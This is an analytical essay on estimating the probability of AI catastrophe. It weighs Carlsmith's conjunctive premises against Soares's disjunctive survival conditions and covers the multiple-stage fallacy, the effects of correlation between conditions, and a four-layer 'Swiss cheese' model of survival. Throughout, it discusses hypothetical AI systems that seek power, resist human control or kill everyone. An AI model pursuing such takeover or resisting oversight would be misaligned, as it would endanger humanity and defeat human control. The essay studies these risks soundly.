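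Very little of this gap comes from disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive. If Carlsmith had adopted Soares's 85% for feasibility, his total would have risen only to 6%. Once APS systems are feasible, Carlsmith's figures give a 7% chance of catastrophe and Soares's give 90%. Soares did say that most of his hope came from having more time than he expected, but that was because he saw so little hope elsewhere.

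Soares said that alignment only had to be too hard to finish between the first team reaching AGI and somebody deploying a dangerous one. The dangerous system wouldn't have to look very good to be deployed, either. He imagined an AI drawing up plans to kill everyone, and a company retraining it until the plans stopped appearing. Carlsmith thought that such a plan would alarm the head of a leading company much more than this suggests, though he was less sure about subtler signs. He also expected developers to work for years with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem. They could deploy these in limited settings, see what went wrong and pull them back, so he doubted that deployment would be like pressing a single red button with no idea what will happen.

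They also disagreed about AI systems able to cause a trillion dollars of damage. Soares thought that such a system would usually be able to kill everyone too. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic and was considering changing his fifth premise. If trillion-dollar damage led to full disempowerment 90% of the time rather than 40%, his 5% would rise to nearly 12% with his other estimates unchanged.

Carlsmith guessed that he was somewhat more hopeful than Soares about many separate things, including the ease of alignment, the speed of progress, the competence of governments and the chance that the whole discussion was confused. When Soares was more than 90% confident in a premise, Carlsmith gave "no" a serious chance, and he wrote that "this adds up".

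Soares gave a less flattering explanation, that a person who wants to look reasonably uncertain will avoid extreme probabilities, so an argument with many steps will produce a small number whatever the subject. Six steps at 50% each give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares objected in particular that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on every step, with survival if any one of them failed. He thought that several things must all go right for us to survive, and that a single failure would lead to catastrophe.

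Soares illustrated this with a short list of steps to survival. In it, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, *and* alignment is pretty easy, *and* researchers approach alignment seriously and competently. Somebody trying to be reasonable might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said the numbers were not his own. He used them to show that a careful, moderate person can arrive at a 5% or a 77.5% chance of ruin, depending on which list they are given.

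Carlsmith found the example helpful but saw its weakness. It depends almost entirely on the claim that survival needs all three conditions, which can't be certain. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years' warning, and a mediocre research community might solve a fairly easy problem. Suppose that survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance when at least one doesn't. The total chance of survival is then about 46%, twice the estimate the list seemed to give.

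Carlsmith also denied that the choice of list is arbitrary. The claim that on New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery, is a conjunction, and anyone judging it should multiply small probabilities. Other claims have fewer natural divisions. In Carlsmith's view, the skill is to find the divisions that exist and to state any common cause, such as general incompetence, as a separate premise. He thought the case for AI catastrophe had at least two or three premises: AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail at it. Soares agreed that some arguments are naturally conjunctive and others disjunctive, but thought that survival was the conjunctive side of this one.

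### Two descriptions of one event

There is no logical reason to prefer either list, because any event can be written as both a disjunction and a conjunction. For any events E and F, E happens exactly when "E and F" or "E and not F" happens, so E is a disjunction. E also happens exactly when "E or F" and "E or not F" are both true, so E is a conjunction. Catastrophe with a warning shot and catastrophe without one are two routes to catastrophe, but listing them separately doesn't change its probability. Anyone can keep splitting events this way to make either side's list as long as they like.

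Someone whose probabilities are consistent will get the same chance of catastrophe from either list. The right-hand column of the table rewrites Carlsmith's argument as a list of ways to survive: 35% that APS systems aren't feasible in time, 13% that they are feasible but nobody has strong reasons to build them, and so on. The six add up to 94.9%, which leaves the same 5.1% for catastrophe. Carlsmith did something similar in his appendix, restating the argument as reasons why things will be fine. Soares replied that this didn't address his objection, and he was right, because the restatement only negated each line of the original list. He was asking for a different list, made up of conditions that must all hold for us to survive.

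People are not consistent, though. In the review, Soares also ran quickly through Carlsmith's six premises and gave them 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. His total from three premises, in the same sitting, had been 77%. He had expected the total to fall when he answered more questions about the same thing. Carlsmith's two versions agree, but he had adjusted them so that they would.

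Multiplying probabilities across a list of steps can lower the estimate of either doom or survival, depending on which one the list describes. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who had split the case for doom into five stages, points out that even a 90% chance of things going wrong at every stage makes doom only 59% likely. If the blogger had instead listed five things that survival needs and given each the same 90% chance, he would have put survival at 59% and doom at 41%.

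It is therefore an empirical question which list leads people to better estimates, and nobody in this dispute had tested it on AI. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft who had forecasting experience defended his method, saying that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events in geopolitics and that considering each step usually corrects them downwards. The same commenter noted that "here are several paths, none of them too improbable" can mislead people as well. But forecasters can learn which way they err on wars and coups because these happen often, and they can't do the same for AGI because it will arrive only once.

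The best suggestion comes from Soares himself: fill in a conjunctive list for each side, then reconcile the two. Someone who accepted both Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the illustrative 22.5% for survival would have accounted for only 27.5% of the probability. The remaining 72.5% would have to come from catastrophes that break one of Carlsmith's premises, survivals that break one of Soares's conditions, or mistakes in the numbers. That person would learn much more from working out which of these it is than from either product.

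Carlsmith had already considered catastrophes that his premises miss. A developer might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He granted that such cases made his 5% estimate a lower bound, but didn't believe they made up more than half of the risk. If he was right, including them would at most roughly double the estimate.

### Getting past a date and getting to safety

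Lifland also reviewed Carlsmith's report. He kept all six premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, and multiplied these to get 30%. A list of steps to catastrophe therefore doesn't have to produce a low estimate if the reader finds most of the steps likely. Lifland still thought the list biases readers towards low estimates, for a reason unrelated to the number of steps.

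In a strategy board game, good players look for "win conditions", positions from which they are very likely to win. Lifland wanted people to think about AI in the same way. The final goal would be a world with so many well-established aligned systems that a misaligned one would have close to no chance of ever upsetting it. Before that, the world might reach stable intermediate states. For example, the major developers might agree to slow down, use weaker AI to police stronger AI, and have a great many researchers, perhaps human brains copied into software, work on alignment.

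Carlsmith's premises lead a reader to imagine one AI system and ask whether it will take over. Lifland thought it better to ask whether humanity would reach a state in which no developer would deploy a system that could take over. That state is much harder to reach when there are many developers and new ones keep appearing, and readers picturing one system easily forget the other systems.

The choice matters because avoiding a catastrophe until 2070 and becoming safe by 2070 are different events. A world with a constant 1% annual risk of AI catastrophe would have about a 61% chance of avoiding one for the 49 years from 2021 to 2070, but only about a 13% chance of avoiding one for 200 years. A forecaster who reports only the 61% is correct but omits that a catastrophe is nearly certain eventually.

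This difference explains some of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares. Carlsmith estimated the chance of an event before a date. Soares was listing what it would take to end the danger, which is why a pivotal act appears near the top. But humanity could fail to reach safety in our lifetimes and still survive them, so Soares needs the further claim that a world full of AGI developers can't stay lucky for long. Yudkowsky's guess that five more organisations could destroy the world within two years of the first is one version of that claim, and the 90% depends on something like it.

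Carlsmith replied to Lifland that "win states" is too broad a category, because the chance of a really good future depends on whether people misuse aligned AI, on nuclear war and engineered diseases, and on whether humanity settles for something mediocre. His report covered none of these. Lifland agreed, but said that one could still ask which states are stable enough to prevent catastrophe without asking which are best. That narrower question seems the right one, and it is within the scope of Carlsmith's report.

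*Thomas Larsen's shortform* goes through the six premises and makes a related complaint, that good outcomes are "also highly conjunctive". The future isn't necessarily good just because one premise fails. Suppose alignment is easy and needs only a little extra computing power. Companies that use the extra power might still gradually lose out to companies that don't. Or somebody might use a perfectly aligned AI to set up a dictatorship, or humanity might build its present moral mistakes into systems that last forever. And if powerful AI never does a trillion dollars of damage, there will be some reason, such as a treaty that holds, much better computer security, or inspectors who shut down dangerous training runs. Larsen wanted a tree with several requirements on the branches leading to success as well as those leading to doom.

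A commenter objected that dictatorship and badly chosen values are not failures of alignment. This is correct for the present comparison, because Carlsmith counted only misaligned power-seeking and Soares left out deliberate misuse, so neither estimate should change on their account. Larsen's example of competition and his remark about the trillion dollars do count. Carlsmith's 35% chance that no such damage occurs depends on some treaty, safeguard or piece of luck working, and his table gives it a single line. Writing out what would have to happen might well lower that 35%.

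### One project or many

One person who replied to Soares's post on disjunctive ruin thought the debate over whether the risk is conjunctive or disjunctive was mostly a distraction from the probabilities, but offered a compromise for people who insisted on having it. They suggested that the risk from any one AGI project is conjunctive, but the risk from all the projects people will ever run is disjunctive, because a single project is enough to cause catastrophe.

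For a single project to cause doom, the author reasoned, four things have to happen. The AGI must pursue goals in a way that gives it a reason to take over if it is misaligned (35% for the first project). Its developers must fail to align it (25%). They must let it reach the outside world, or fail to stop it (75%). And it must be powerful enough to succeed (80%). The product of these is 5.25%. The author could imagine small amounts of evidence justifying much gloomier figures of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95%, but even their product is only 45%, so humanity would be more likely than not to survive its first AGI.

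Humanity then has to survive the next project. Ten projects, each with an independent 5.25% risk, would have about a 42% chance of producing at least one catastrophe. At the more pessimistic figure, four projects would push the chance past 90%, which is Soares's number.

The author's estimate for all projects together was about 25%, well below 42%, for two reasons. First, the projects are highly correlated, so if alignment is easy for one company, it is probably easy for the next. In the extreme case where a single shared fact decided every outcome, ten projects would be no more dangerous than one. Second, developers should learn, and aligned AGIs could help to align later models and to watch for and fight misaligned ones. If learning made each project a fifth less risky than the one before it, the total risk would level off at about 23%, however many projects followed, whereas with a constant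 risk per project it would climb towards certainty. In these terms, Lifland's safe state is a world where the risk per project has fallen fast enough for the total to stop growing.

If most of the danger lies in later projects, alignment methods have to keep working on more powerful systems, since in the typical disaster scenario a method works once and then fails. In that case, the number of organisations able to build AGI also has to stay small, because latecomers are likely to be less careful than the specialists who got there first.

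Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute both the 25% for failing to align the first AGI and the assumption that the risk is spread over a series of projects. If abilities jump sharply, one project carries almost all of the risk and there is little chance to learn from it. The author had believed something close to this until shortly before writing, but gave it up because progress was looking smoother. Developments since then have tended to support that change of mind, at least as far as abilities are concerned.

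The reply also disputed particular conditions on Soares's list. Its author thought there was a more than 95% chance that some workable strategy for using an early AGI exists, if everything else goes well. The author also thought the condition that alignment researchers have a central part in building AGI had basically been met already. This second judgment is too generous, given how little power some safety staff seem to have had at OpenAI. But even if both points are right, they don't change the overall estimate much. If sixteen equally likely, independent conditions leave a 10% chance of survival, making two of them certain raises it only to about 13%. To get a much higher estimate, a critic has to show that most of the conditions are likely to hold, or that survival doesn't need them all.

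### Is each failure enough on its own?

An argument in 2023 centred on that second possibility. In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, published that April, Colbourn (2023) observed that people seemed to start from either "default doom" or "default we're fine". He asked those who put the risk at 1–10% what they thought would happen in the other 90–99% of cases. Less than two weeks later, he gave his own answer in *P(doom|AGI) is high*, putting the chance of doom, given AGI, at about 90%.

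Colbourn saw four separate unsolved problems: giving an AI the right objective, making sure it adopts that objective, preventing misuse, and coordinating the many people who will have such systems. Progress on one leaves the others unsolved, and every solution has to be flawless against a superhuman AI, so he concluded that people should reason disjunctively and treat doom as the default. He offered $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that the risk was 10% or less.

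A commenter who posts as violet hour replied that nobody had a detailed technical argument for a risk above 10% either, and asked what the disjuncts were. To call doom disjunctive, one has to show that each failure would probably be fatal *by itself*, with everything else going well. When negated, Soares's three-part example becomes the claim that humanity dies if it has less than 20 years to prepare, if alignment isn't pretty easy, or if the research culture isn't competent. But violet hour didn't think doom was more than 90% likely in a world that has less than 20 years, but where alignment is pretty easy and competent people are working on it. To believe that, one would already have to assume that AIs will by default care nothing for human survival and will grab as much influence as they can. The argument would then rest on those assumptions, and the three-part list would add little.

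Colbourn answered that 20 years was a red herring, since there might be only two. He asked whether it wasn't obvious that nobody had come close to solving any of his four problems, and added that an optimist must defeat all of them because they are disjuncts. The point about two years is fair and makes the example much more frightening, but the rest misses the objection. A problem could be unsolved and still not kill everyone if people had solved the other three. The pessimist has to show that each problem is enough to cause ruin by itself before the optimist has to defeat them all.

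In a separate note, violet hour gave their own rough estimate and warned readers not to take the numbers seriously. Three premises, at 98%, 7% and 83%, multiply to about a 6% chance of extinction if transformative AI arrives. The estimate is low almost entirely because of the 7%, so if it is wrong, the number of premises is not the reason.

Their test gives mixed results on Soares's sixteen conditions, so the list is disjunctive in some places and not in others. If the other fifteen were met, humanity would probably survive a leak, but it might not survive managers trusting a fake solution. The danger from a clumsy government falls somewhere between the two.

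A pessimist has one good reply left, which is that fifteen successes and a single failure is an unlikely outcome, because companies that leak often also cut corners and ignore their safety staff. Several failures could be fatal together even if none would be fatal alone. This may well be the most realistic way for things to go wrong, but it is a conjunctive account of ruin, and it requires an estimate of how often the failures coincide.

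## Is it a mistake to multiply the conditions together?

Multiplying probabilities accounts for how often failures coincide only if each probability is estimated assuming that the earlier conditions have held. People at MIRI knew this. Yudkowsky had named the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016, and Soares had accused Carlsmith of something like it, but Soares's own list of sixteen conditions is open to the same criticism.

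### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages, from the early free-for-all to the party convention, and gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 1.6%.

By the following March, Trump had got through four of the stages. Two more at 50% each would have left him a 25% chance, but people betting in prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky thought a low forecast in August might have been reasonable, since Trump had surprised a lot of people. He objected to the method, because anyone can use it to make almost any event look unlikely, including events that then happen.

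The main mistake, in his view, is to give each stage the probability it seems to have today. The fifth stage should get the probability that Trump would win it after winning the first four, and a candidate who had done that would be much stronger than the one Silver assessed in August. Even people who know to make this adjustment tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it.

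Silver's figures also show the reluctance to give extreme probabilities that Soares saw in Carlsmith's. The market's 74% required something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Yudkowsky remarked how overconfident those figures would have sounded without a market behind them. He added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

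He also warned that forecasters forget other routes to the same outcome, and so treat a stage as necessary when it isn't. He didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case.

Silver later agreed that he had been wrong, though by less than the story suggests. MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a discussion of his apology, quotes him as saying that 2% or 5% was too low but 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. A total of 10% needs an average of 68% per stage, and 15% needs 73%. By his own later standard, he was about 20 percentage points too low at each stage, and multiplying the stages made the total too low by a factor of six to ten. The Advocate quotes him admitting a second problem, that the early odds were educated guesses and did not come from a statistical model.

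### The chain rule

Steven Byrnes has joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that there is something wrong with the multiplication itself. The chain rule of probability states that, for any events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and the same pattern continues for as many events as one likes. It holds however strongly the events depend on one another. Byrnes thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had noticed something real, but that too many readers had picked up the name and skipped the explanation. The actual mistakes are treating optional stages as required and failing to imagine properly that the earlier stages have happened.

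One forum commenter illustrated the rule with a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, with each colour equally likely. The chance of drawing a hundred blue beans in a row is one in three, because if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too. Multiplying one third by itself a hundred times would wrongly give a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

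Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of his chances with cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman had multiplied about thirty probabilities. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his figures were conditional all along. For instance, his probability that his cryonics company would go bankrupt covered only worlds in which society had not collapsed first. He had also considered that if people ever learned to run his mind as a simulation, computers would probably be cheap enough by then for them to do it. He said that he had included only one route to success because he saw no others worth counting, and that he had wanted cryonics to work.

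This answers most of the charge, but a commenter who defended Yudkowsky found a weak point. By Kaufman's figures, the freezing and storage had only about a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, something would have to explain it, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and in that case nearly all of the later steps would be more likely to succeed too. Revising thirty estimates for every such explanation would be daunting, and Kaufman called this a real drawback of the method.

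Kaufman still thought the method was a good one. Businesses estimate how many people will complete each step on the way to a purchase and then multiply, and he said this works much better than guessing the final number directly. Yudkowsky had given only two examples of failure, and Kaufman wanted many more before deciding whether the approach helps or hurts. However, his business example is a favourable case, because a company can count how many customers complete each step and correct its estimates the next month. Nobody has that kind of record for Soares's conditions.

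### Soares's answer

In the July post, Soares imagined a reader objecting that he had warned people about the multiple-stage fallacy and was now committing it in reverse, by multiplying the fairly low chances of several things going right when those things are probably correlated.

He agreed that the conditions are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence. Solving one problem would be evidence that people can solve the others, so survival is more likely than the product of the separate probabilities. He added that however many problems he listed, he could not push the chance of survival below the chance that he is "simply wrong" about how competent humanity will be.

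He took little comfort from this, because he thought humanity was deep in a "competence-hole" and that a shock would not get it out. After the 2012 American election, he had sensed a pressure among voters that he hoped would push the left towards the Enlightenment and the right towards libertarianism. He wrote that the pressure was real, but the 2016 election was not what he had hoped for. His remaining hope came mostly from the chance that he was wrong, about competence or about the whole model. He saw only a tiny chance that humanity was as incompetent as he thought and would still meet all the conditions.

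We can test this answer with a small model that uses invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent about AGI. If it is, each of the sixteen conditions has a 95% chance of holding, and if it isn't, each has a 50% chance. In each case, the conditions are independent of one another.

If we don't know whether humanity is competent, each condition has a 54.5% chance of being met. Treating the sixteen conditions as independent and multiplying their chances together gives a survival chance of about 0.006%. But the conditions all depend on humanity's competence, so the two cases have to be calculated separately. There is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, and a competent humanity meets all sixteen conditions 44% of the time, which adds 4.4 percentage points to the chance of survival. The incompetent case adds about a thousandth of a percentage point. The chance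 of survival is therefore about 4.4%, more than 700 times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

Applying the chain rule one condition at a time gives the same answer. Each success is evidence that humanity is competent, which raises the probability that the next condition will be met.

| Conditions met so far | Chance that humanity is competent | Chance that the next condition holds |
|---|---|---|
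| 0 | 10% | 54.5% |
| 1 | 17% | 58% |
| 4 | 59% | 77% |
| 8 | 95% | 93% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 95% |

Anyone who kept writing 54.5% in the last column would be making Silver's mistake. Soares was right that correlation matters and about its direction.

His floor is less solid. In this model there is a 10% chance that he is wrong about competence, yet survival is only 4.4% likely. With fifty conditions it drops to 0.8%. Whether a floor exists depends on how much competence guarantees:

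| Chance of each condition if humanity is competent | Survival with 16 conditions | Survival with 50 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9% | 0.05% |
| 95% | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 8.5% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

So the chance of survival stays near 10% only if competence makes each condition nearly certain. Soares may well have meant competence in that strong sense. If so, the chance that humanity is competent should be lower than the chance that it merely does better than he expects.

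The source of the extra conditions also matters. If someone gets to fifty by splitting the original sixteen into smaller pieces, the world is no more dangerous than before, and a competent humanity should have about a 98.4% chance on each piece instead of 95%. Anyone who keeps using 95% is committing the multiple-stage fallacy again. If the extra conditions are newly discovered dangers, the chance of survival really does fall to 0.8%.

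The 50% figure for an incompetent humanity is also somewhat suspect. If such a humanity had a 90% chance of meeting each condition, the total chance of survival would rise to 21%, and most of that would come from humanity surviving despite its incompetence. To keep the chance of ruin above 90%, Soares needs the typical condition to be seriously doubtful, not just less than certain, in the world he thinks we live in.

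### How much can correlation change?

Even if we know nothing about how the conditions depend on one another, the chance that all of them hold can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. It also can't be lower than 100% minus the sum of the separate chances of failure (or zero, if that is negative). If there are sixteen conditions and each is 95% likely, the chance of survival is therefore between 20% and 95%. It is 20% if no two failures ever happen together, 44% if the conditions are independent, and 95% if the failures always happen together.

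The same limits show how pessimistic someone must be about each condition to reach a 90% chance of ruin this way. If no two failures coincide, an average failure chance of 5.6% per condition is enough. If failures are independent and equally likely, each condition needs a failure chance of about 13%. If they always coincide, each needs a failure chance of 90%.

Soares's reply to the charge of bad multiplication is a good one, but it gives up a fair amount of the claim in his post's title. The more he explains the failures by a single cause, humanity's incompetence, the less the length of his list matters. In the extreme case, meeting all sixteen conditions is no harder than meeting one. Ruin might still be very likely, but the reason would be humanity's incompetence, and "disjunctive" would be a poor description of the argument.

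Where one success is enough for survival, correlation has the opposite effect. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) discusses a model by three other philosophers in which any one of four things saves humanity: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the powerful AIs turn out to be aligned, or people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all four fail and humanity is doomed is 6.25%.

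Grossi objects that people would probably use AI to oversee AI, which would be useless if alignment had failed. He assumes that half of all oversight would depend on AI, which cuts the chance of oversight working after alignment fails from 50% to 25% and raises the chance of doom by half, to about 9.4%. He contrasts this with the measures against COVID-19. Governments closed borders, households limited who went shopping, and individuals washed their hands, and the failure of one measure didn't stop the others from working.

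Correlation between Soares's conditions raises the chance of survival if every condition is required. If some conditions can substitute for others, correlation may lower that chance, because a shared cause such as human incompetence would tend to make a condition and its backup fail together. Soares mentions only the first effect.

### The reverse fallacy

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has described a reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen, slightly overestimating the chance of each, and adding the estimates. If humanity could fail in sixteen independent ways, each with a true chance of 3%, the chance of at least one failure would be 39%. Someone who puts each at 6% and adds the estimates gets 96%.

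Two errors contribute to that figure. Doubling each estimate but combining them correctly would give 63%. The rest comes from the double counting caused by adding the estimates.

There is some evidence that listing the ways something could happen inflates people's estimates of how likely it is. When people in one experiment judged the share of American deaths due to natural causes, they said 58%. Others judged cancer, heart attacks and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. In another study, men who had planned searches for missing people thought it more likely that a person had left the search area if they first considered five ways it could have happened. But a third group of researchers found that people's estimates fell when the listed examples were untypical. A list of strange AI disasters might therefore make some readers less worried.

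As the forum writer noted, people rarely add up the probabilities openly. They say that the case for something is disjunctive and leave the overestimates implicit. The charge could apply to Soares here, because he gave no probability for each condition, so nobody can check whether he exaggerated the difficulty of any of them. But he didn't add anything up either, and his 90% is a judgement about the whole. A reader who goes through the list assigning probabilities is more likely to make the mistake. Giving every condition an 80% chance and assuming independence leads to less than a 3% chance of survival, and people often say 80% about things they have hardly thought about.

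MIRI's Max Harms gives an example of the error in his reply to the blogger mentioned earlier, who had defended a 2.6% estimate of doom by saying that each figure assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms answered that people can tell themselves they are making that assumption without actually making it. He imagined someone estimating whether humanity would survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. A 99% chance of survival feels reasonable for a single year such as 2093, but multiplying a hundred such figures together gives a 63% chance of doom.

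The mistake is to choose a risk for 2093 without picturing a world that has survived until then. Suppose it is equally likely that there is no danger or that the danger is 2% every year. The risk in the first year is 1%, just as before, but the risk over the century is only 43%, because each year without disaster is evidence that there is no danger. Harms was criticising an optimist, but his warning applies equally to a pessimist's list of conditions.

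Another forum writer made this objection to MIRI's general argument in an invented dialogue. The pessimist says that perhaps two dozen things will change when AIs become too strong to correct, and that people won't deal with them all on the first try. The optimist calls this a multiple-stage fallacy. If 24 independent steps each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 29%. For a 90% chance overall, each step would need about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. By the same reasoning, the optimist says, nobody could build a program that makes attractive pictures, since it would have to get hands, birds and colour combinations right. Such programs do exist, because these problems are not independent.

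A commenter objected that developers did not get image generation right on the first try. The early programs were terrible, and they were easy to improve because a bad picture does no harm. This objection is strong where the first critical try really allows no second chance, since engineers can justify a figure like 99.6% for a component's reliability only after watching many of them fail. But it doesn't answer the optimist's other point, that the same general improvements helped with both hands and birds, and something similar could be true of alignment. If so, two dozen changes might amount to three or four separate problems, and nobody should start by assuming there are 24.

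### The evidence about competence

Once we allow for correlation between the conditions, most of Soares's argument depends on how competently humanity handles AGI. He wrote that his confidence could come "crashing down" if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else. As evidence that this won't happen, he cited the American response to the pandemic and the state of alignment research.

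How strongly the pandemic counts as evidence about humanity's competence depends on how closely it resembles the tasks ahead. Suppose someone starts out giving competence a 50% chance. If the pandemic was a test like the conditions in the model above, which a competent humanity fails 5% of the time and an incompetent one 50%, failing it lowers the chance of competence to 9%. That is close to the model's 10%, so one clear test would be enough for Soares's purposes. But a humanity able to handle AGI might still have bungled COVID-19. If it had a 30% chance of doing so, against 60% for a humanity that can't handle AGI, the chance of competence falls only to 33%. Survival in the model is then about 15%, which is still alarming but outside the range Soares claimed.

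The second set of figures seems nearer the truth. The American government that obstructed testing also paid for vaccines that companies developed in less than a year, so competence varied enormously between tasks even within one emergency. Soares's reply relies on a single level of competence for all of humanity, which is a crude summary of that record.

The state of alignment research has a different weakness as evidence of incompetence, because Soares's verdict on the field depends on his being right about the sharp left turn. The field's neglect of it is a serious collective failure if he is right, but otherwise many researchers were working sensibly. A reader has to accept much of his view of alignment before the state of the field counts as evidence of incompetence, so it can't count as independent evidence.

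Soares offers one reason to think the incompetence is general. He wrote that technical people know their own field is in a shambles and imagine that the policy people have things under control, while policy people imagine the reverse. A commenter had formed the same impression over several months. If each group is right about its own field, neither has things under control. But insiders see an organisation's faults more clearly than outsiders do, even when it works well, so their complaints are only modest evidence.

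The conditions may also seem to go together partly because of the people judging them. One analyst compared the probabilities that different reviewers had given to Carlsmith's six premises. In 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, reviewers who thought one premise more likely also tended to think the other more likely. The analyst warned readers to put almost no trust in so small a sample. If the pattern is real, it suggests that people bring a general optimism or pessimism to every item on such a list. Sixteen disagreements with Soares might then all come from one general disagreement, and arguing about the items separately would do little to settle it.

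Humanity's competence can also change. Another commenter suggested that AI might improve how people reason, argue and plan before AGI arrives, which would make raising that competence very hard rather than impossible. The commenter guessed Soares would reply that any AI good enough at planning to make a big difference would already be dangerous.

Events since 2022 are more relevant evidence than a pandemic, but Byrnes distinguishes between fixing problems after they happen and preventing them, which limits how much those events prove. If a team has fixed three problems only after each one happened, its record should make us *less* confident that it will prevent a fourth, since it prevented none of the others. A team that prevents small problems gives more reason for hope about large ones. When OpenAI paused training and added safeguards after the break-in at Hugging Face, it was repairing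 a failure that had already happened. That ability helps with most of Soares's conditions, where a company can recover from a mistake, but it is little help with an AI that kills everyone.

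## Could humanity survive without meeting the conditions?

The calculations so far mostly treat meeting Soares's conditions as the only way to survive. If there are other ways, humanity could miss half the conditions and still survive. Soares allowed for three exceptions. Good enough technical work might make up for poor coordination or a badly run company, whole-brain emulation might arrive before AGI, and his model might be wrong.

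Soares still put ruin above 90% because he thought all three unlikely. He saw hardly anyone working on what he considered the central technical problems, so he had little reason to expect a solution good enough to rescue careless companies. He was also pessimistic about every strategy he knew of that avoided AGI. He gave no figure for the chance that his model was wrong, but his estimate of ruin implies that it is small. Suppose there are four ways to escape ruin, counting success on all the conditions as one of them, and each has a 3% chance of working if the others have failed. Together they give humanity about an 11.5% chance of survival, which puts ruin below 90%. He therefore has to be very confident that each will fail.

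Lintz's example of a cheap, easily checked technical solution shows how one success can make up for other failures. With such a method, a short lead would matter much less and a leak of the method would help, so most of the conditions about time and secrecy would no longer apply. Humanity would have fewer conditions to meet, but one of them would be harder, because such a method is much more difficult to find than one that works only when applied carefully.

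### Four layers of safety

The model that Grossi criticised comes from *AI Survival Stories*, in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways to survive, any one of which is enough. Scientific barriers or a ban would keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. Alignment, or oversight that catches and disables dangerous systems, would keep a powerful AI from destroying humanity. They compare these four layers of safety to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up.

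Their question is broader than Soares's. They look a few thousand years ahead and include destruction by terrorists who misuse AI. They also count it as doom if the population collapses for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They would not count it as doom if an AI ran the government but left people a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

Cappelen and colleagues see three problems with the hope that superintelligence is too hard to build. First, once AI can do AI research, each improvement may speed up the next. Second, even without superintelligence, millions of AIs of ordinary human ability could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. Third, language models have improved predictably as developers spent more on computing. Critics answer that more computing won't teach a model to plan, or that developers will run out of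 human writing to train on. Cappelen and colleagues think such obstacles matter more for the next few decades than for the next few millennia. A delay of several decades would matter a great deal to Soares's forecast, which covers only our lifetimes, but the steady progress since 2022 makes such a delay hard to count on.

A ban faces different obstacles. People don't agree that AI threatens their survival, governments and companies want the benefits, and each developer knows its rivals may continue if it stops. Stopping also gets harder as society comes to depend on AI. Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways a ban might still happen. Public debate might persuade governments, as it eventually did with slavery. Future AIs might persuade people. Or accidents might frighten everyone into agreement, if they were large, clearly the fault of an AI, and hard to blame on a feature engineers could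 fix. Small accidents are likely but easy to ignore, while one that killed half of humanity would surely be enough but is much less likely.

As evidence that people saw no emergency, they quote Amodei, who said in a 2024 interview, "We don't have clear and present danger." The break-in at Hugging Face later helped change his mind about slowing down, though not about stopping.

Cappelen and colleagues require less of alignment than Soares does. An AI needn't share human values as long as it has no reason to destroy us. It might care only about mathematics, or leave to explore space. However, companies want AIs that advance their interests against other firms', and AIs with almost any goal will compete with people for energy and materials and may resist human control. Cappelen and colleagues don't expect training on human feedback to prevent this in the long run. They also argue that if a very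 intelligent AI flew off into space and left everyone unharmed, its developers would build a more useful one. The next AI might not be harmless, which is why Soares also wanted a way to stop other developers.

Oversight has to work when everything else has failed, but human supervisors can miss things and shutdown switches can break. Even a small annual risk adds up over thousands of years. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving is 95% over 50 years but only 5% over 3,000. AI might help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect the danger to outgrow them from time to time, and one such period could destroy humanity. They also expect developers to respond to a safe system by building a more powerful one. These arguments are strong over millennia but much weaker over a lifetime, so to use them, Soares would have to add that the annual risk will be high.

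### From four layers to a probability

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of doom by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that the previous layers have failed. They do this for several imaginary people, and the table shows how likely each person thinks each layer is to work. The last row, which isn't theirs, shows the chance of working that would produce Soares's 90% if it were the same for every layer.

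| | Science too hard | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
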